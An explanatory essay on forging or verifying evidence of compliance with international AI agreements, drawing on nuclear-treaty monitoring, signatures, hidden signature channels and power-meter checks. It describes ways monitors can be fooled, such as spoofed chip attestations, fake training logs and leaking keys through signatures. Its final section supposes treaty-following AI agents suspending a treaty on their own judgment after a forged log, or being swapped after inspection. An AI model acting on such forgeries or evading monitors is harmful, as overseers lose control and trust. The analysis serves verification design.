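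Cryptographers have also designed signatures that convince only a chosen recipient. Markus Jakobsson, Kazue Sako and Russell Impagliazzo described one method in 1996. If Washington used it to send Beijing a promise, the signature would prove that the signer held either Washington's secret key or Beijing's. Beijing would know that it had not signed the message, so it could conclude that Washington had. A newspaper that obtained the file could not conclude this, because Beijing could have produced an identical-looking signature. The shared codes used for crisis messages have the same effect, but unlike this method, they require the governments to exchange a secret first.

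With such a signature, unlike an ordinary one, a thief who steals Beijing's key can send Beijing messages that appear to come from Washington. The deniability may also be less useful in practice than in theory, since newspapers and their readers often believe leaked documents that carry no signature.

The larger drawback is that if Washington broke the promise, Beijing could not use the signature to convince a court or an ally that Washington had made it. Even a later Chinese government might wonder whether its predecessors had forged the signature. With a deniable signature, Khrushchev would have known for certain that the offer came from Kennedy, but his ambassador had already heard it in person. Such a signature would be more useful to leaders who negotiate at a distance and can no longer trust that a familiar voice is real.

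As a compromise, Washington could send Beijing the deniable version and leave an ordinary signed copy with a neutral state such as Switzerland. The Swiss would check that the two texts matched, release the signed copy only if an agreed panel asked for it after a complaint, and destroy it once the promise had been carried out. Beijing could then prove a broken promise without being able to publish the proof whenever it liked. Washington would have to trust the Swiss to keep the copy safe, and a president as cautious as Kennedy might refuse even this arrangement.

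## Can the evidence that an AI agreement is being kept be forged?

To learn whether a rival is keeping an AI agreement, a government needs evidence from the rival's own data centres, where the rival can most easily tamper with it. American engineers faced the same problem from about 1970, when they planned how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests.

### A sensor on the other side's land

Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union agree to stop testing nuclear weapons, and each buries seismometers on the other's territory to detect explosions. The Soviet Union could hide a test by replacing an American instrument's readings with those from a quiet day. It would also worry that the instrument was sending intelligence home, and it could not check for this if the readings were encrypted to prevent forgery.

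Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, worked on a system that would let the host read everything and forge nothing. As Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains, it works roughly like this:

1. The instrument adds an authenticator, a pattern that the receiver expects, to each block of readings. The pattern might be 16 zeros after a 48-bit block.
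2. It encrypts the readings and the pattern together, so that a change to any part scrambles the whole block.
3. The receiver decrypts the block and accepts it only if the 16 zeros appear. A forger who sends a random number has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success.

With ordinary encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts a message, so anyone who had the key before a message went out could forge readings. The host could therefore receive the key only afterward. Public-key cryptography removed this delay. In this form of digital signature, the instrument encrypts each message with a secret key. The host holds a public key that can decrypt but not encrypt, so the host can read every message before passing it on.

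The instrument also needs physical protection. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes seismometers in a steel tube, lowered into a drill hole under concrete, where they would detect anyone digging. The instrument has to generate its keys after both sides have sealed it. Otherwise a government could disown a reading by claiming that a defector had leaked the key. To guard against hidden functions, one side builds several instruments and the other takes some of them apart. If one of ten instruments is rigged and the other side dismantles nine at random, it will miss the rigged one only one time in ten.

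The host could still be falsely accused, because a monitor that knew the secret key could forge readings of an explosion. Simmons's 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* solves this by chaining two or more authenticators, one from each party. Each government needs to trust only the authenticator it supplied, and a forgery escapes detection only if all the parties conspire. Third countries can therefore trust the readings too.

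### Ten hidden bits

In 1978 the United States was considering a plan to hide its Minuteman missiles by moving 100 of them among 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would send a signed message showing only whether the silo held a missile. The Americans would shuffle the sensors before installing them, so Moscow would be able to count the missiles but not locate them.

Simmons discovered that the signature could carry a second message. In the simplest version, the sensor has two secret keys, and a message encrypted with either one decrypts correctly with the same public key. The Americans would decrypt the message, read "full" and find nothing wrong. The Soviets, who knew both keys, could tell which one the sensor had used and so learn one extra bit. Ten such bits could identify one silo out of 1,024, so Moscow would know where to aim.

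Many signature methods leave far more room for a hidden message. The Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), an American standard from the 1990s, uses a new random number in every signature. A rigged sensor can try random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature encode the silo's number, which takes about 1,024 attempts on average. If the receiver also knows the signing key, the sensor can use the secret message as the random number. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, put the capacity at potentially a couple of hundred bits per signature.

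The United States never used the scheme. Simmons blamed its cost, according to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), while *Nuclear Command and Control* cites the cooling of relations after the 1980 election. The chapter recommends signing with a method such as RSA that gives the signer no random number to choose. This advice still matters because both of NIST's new quantum-resistant signature standards use random numbers by default.

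In an AI data centre, a channel of this size would be far too slow to leak a large model. A model with a trillion eight-bit parameters contains 8 trillion bits. At 200 bits per signature and one signature a second, a monitoring device would need more than 1,200 years to send it. But the device could leak a 256-bit encryption key in two signatures, and a spy could use the key to decrypt a stolen copy of the model. The host should therefore keep such keys out of reach of monitoring devices.

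### How monitors sign their data today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a worldwide network that monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles. Sandia's 1996 paper *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key authentication at every critical station. Stations now sign their data with secret keys held in tamper-resistant hardware, and headquarters signs the commands it sends back. The system also needs trained operators, and in April 2026 the organisation scheduled a three-day course on generating station keys and installing certificates, according to CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*.

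Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes how a similar, unnamed body divided control among countries that distrusted one another. Several operators had to approve each station's certificate. Sensors in the air, the sea and the ground checked one another, so a forger who controlled one station would still have had to account for the readings from the rest. Some member countries preferred DSA to RSA because RSA can also encrypt, and they did not want to spread encryption technology. However, the DSA signatures they accepted have room for Simmons's hidden messages.

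A signature does not protect a reading that someone alters before the station signs it. GCN (2021) reported that researchers who examined seismic equipment obtained usernames for some devices and a password for another. An intruder with such access could change station names or remove the satellite time from the data, which might help a country hide a nuclear test.

The operator of a nuclear site inspected by the IAEA controls the building and often the network. The agency's cameras and radiation detectors run for weeks without an inspector present, and according to the IAEA, inspectors then check whether the operator's activities match its declarations. Smartt reported in 2022, in *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards*, that sending data from such equipment directly to headquarters was becoming much more common.

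*Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (Coram, Hymel and colleagues) describes an electronic seal for containers of nuclear material. The seal signs and encrypts every message, and destroys its keys if someone opens it. One version had a serious weakness. It sent its public key to headquarters over the operator's network, where encryption was the only obstacle to the operator substituting its own key and forging messages. In the next version, the agency's own device signs the seal's public key before the seal leaves a secure building, so headquarters would notice a replacement.

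### What a state could fake about its AI

AI agreements would need several kinds of evidence, because a rival has more ways to hide a training run than an explosion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, based on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. The layers include features built into chips, devices attached to chips, and information from staff and spies. The maturity estimates below come from that paper and from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

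| Evidence | Who could fake it | What could expose the fake | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports signed by AI chips | A host that extracts a chip's key, or a manufacturer that builds in a back door | Inspectors who count the chips, and power meters | Unsolved technical problems; existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps, which copy data passing between chips | A host that stages harmless traffic or bypasses the tap | Inspection of the cabling, and repeat runs of the declared work | Can be fitted to existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
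| Training logs | A company or state that invents a harmless run | Repeat runs in a data centre both sides trust | Needs trusted data centres and better tests for spoofed runs |
| Data-centre inspections | A host that moves chips between visits | Cameras and chip makers' sales records | Possible immediately if the host grants access |
| Whistleblowers | An employer that coaches its staff, or a rival that invents a witness | Separate interviews, site visits and intelligence | Ready to use, but of uncertain effectiveness |

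A chip could show roughly where it is by replying to servers around the world, since a distant chip takes longer to answer. It would sign each reply with its secret key. A host that extracted this key could leave an ordinary computer at the declared site to answer while the chip worked elsewhere. Inspectors could catch this by visiting the site and looking for the chip.

To check a training log, a verifier can repeat short, randomly chosen stretches of the run and compare the results with the log. But according to Baker and colleagues, detecting code and data designed to fool this check is an open problem. A log can also describe one training run accurately and omit another.

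Safety tests have a similar weakness, because a state could submit a harmless model for testing and deploy another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests running the model in a protected part of the chip and confirming that it is the model that was tested. It warns that existing chips may not withstand tampering by a determined government.

Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could offer some assurance sooner, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The layers are also less independent in practice than in theory, because a state that controls the building, the power company and the staff's passports can interfere with several at once.

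### Checking declared work against electricity use

A false account of what the chips did has to match the electricity they used. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips declares 12 million chip-hours of work over 90 days, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Its maximum for that period is 10,000 × 2,160 hours, or 21.6 million chip-hours. Assume that, including cooling, a busy chip draws 1 kilowatt and an idle chip draws 0.3 kilowatts.

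If *B* is the number of busy chip-hours in millions, the electricity used, in millions of kilowatt-hours, is:

0.3 × (21.6 − *B*) + 1 × *B* = 6.48 + 0.7*B*

The declared 12 million chip-hours would need 14.88 million kilowatt-hours. If the meter shows 17.68 million, *B* is 16, and the declaration leaves out 4 million chip-hours. That is the work of 1,850 chips running nonstop for the whole period. At 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip, it comes to about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If the agreement banned undeclared training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the missing chip-hours would be enough for a run nearly six times the limit.

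A small error could hide a smaller violation. If the combined error from the meter and the assumptions about the chips were 5 per cent of the reading, the host could conceal about 1.3 million chip-hours, nearly twice what a banned run needs. The error would have to be below about 2.7 per cent to rule out a hidden banned run.

A cheat could also try to make the figures agree. Altering the meter would be risky if inspectors had installed and sealed it and could compare it with the power company's bills. Adding 4 million invented chip-hours to the declaration would make a quarter of the declared work false. If the jobs were of similar size, inspectors who repeated 20 of them chosen at random would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one fake.

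It would be harder to catch a host that declared only real jobs but claimed that each had taken a third longer than it did, because every repeat run would produce the right result. The verifier would have to show that the job should have finished sooner, and the host could blame slow software. Baker and colleagues treat this too as an open problem, since nobody can yet reliably predict how efficiently a job should run and how much power it should draw.

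The meter also doesn't cover chips elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory because hidden data centres may be difficult to find and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. This seems the better approach, since few factories can make advanced chips, but it works less well for chips that a country bought before tracking began.

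### Forged proof of a rival's breach

A government that wants to leave an agreement can claim the other side broke it first. The forged Niger papers supported governments that wanted a war, and a fake training log, a leaked memo or a recording of an anonymous engineer could support a government that wants to resume a banned project.

The monitoring state could also fake a sensor's readings if the sensor authenticated them with a shared-key code, like those used for crisis messages. *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data* (Mukhortova and Afonin) compares these codes with digital signatures for test-ban inspections. It recommends the codes for large volumes of routine data, because they are faster, and signatures for critical evidence. In an AI agreement, any reading that could support an accusation should carry signatures from equipment that each side supplied,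 as in Simmons's chain.

Mukhortova and Afonin also suggest signatures that only the monitoring organisation and the inspected state can check, partly to protect inspectors from blackmail. Like other signatures meant for a chosen recipient, these would be no use in persuading an ally to impose sanctions, because the ally could not check them.

Suppose a leaked log lists 2,000 chips in a named data centre as having trained a banned model in March. The lack of a valid signature would not clear the accused state, because a real secret run would also have produced an unsigned log. A better defence is to show what the chips were doing instead. If the state had made a confidential declaration beforehand, it could reveal only the entry for that building. Inspectors could compare the declared work with the sealed meter's readings for March and repeat a few jobs in a data centre both sides trusted.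 They could publish only whether the chip-hours added up, which would keep the company's code and models secret.

Some of the evidence may still contain secrets. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a device called the Red Box, which checks that data came from genuine monitoring equipment and signs them before the host sees them. The host can then review the data and remove sensitive parts, and the monitor can still trust the rest. But the monitor would need to see where data had been removed, because a host that had broken the agreement would remove the incriminating parts. The two sides could agree in advance how much the host may remove, and let a neutral inspector examine anything else the host wants to remove.

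This defence depends on the accuser naming a place and a date. No state can prove that it has no secret data centre anywhere. Other governments should therefore be cautious about an accusation that nobody can check, even though an honest whistleblower may not know where the chips are.

A forger would name a site that the accused state cannot open without exposing secrets, such as an intelligence agency's computing centre. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. This rule is reasonable because a cheating state could otherwise avoid detection by refusing, but it lets a forger make an innocent state choose between looking guilty and exposing its secrets. The parties could reduce the problem by agreeing on limited inspections of sensitive sites. For example, inspectors might measure the electricity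 entering a building without going inside. Low power use would at least rule out a very large training run there.

A forged memo or recording is harder to answer because it may not mention any computing work. The accused state could produce the engineer whose voice was on the recording, but few people abroad would believe a denial from someone living under that government's control. Baker and colleagues favour whistleblowing that is narrow in scope and not public. This would protect real witnesses and make forgery less rewarding, since inspectors could question a supposed witness before the accusation reached the news.

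### Agents that obey a treaty

Some legal scholars hope to reduce the need for monitoring by building AI systems that obey treaties. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. An agent managing a government's computing centres, for instance, would refuse to start a training run above the agreed limit. The article says this could let states make credible promises about their agents' future behaviour, if they can overcome the remaining technical, legal and political obstacles. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a similar design is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

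The proposal relies on a stable, certified treaty text. Officials who remember the negotiations could notice a false clause in an ordinary treaty, but thousands of agents might act on one as soon as they loaded it. Each agent should therefore check both governments' signatures and the entry in the public log before it accepts a text or an amendment.

Forged evidence of a breach could be just as dangerous. Under article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach by one state can allow the other to suspend a treaty. An AI agent that could decide for itself whether to suspend the treaty might conclude from a fake training log that the limits no longer applied. Governments could prevent this by requiring the agent to keep obeying the treaty until it received a signed notice of suspension from officials authorized to send one.

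The other government would also need proof that the agents in use were the ones built to follow the treaty. A state could show inspectors a treaty-following agent and then run a different one, so relying on such agents would still require chips and inspections that can show which model is running.
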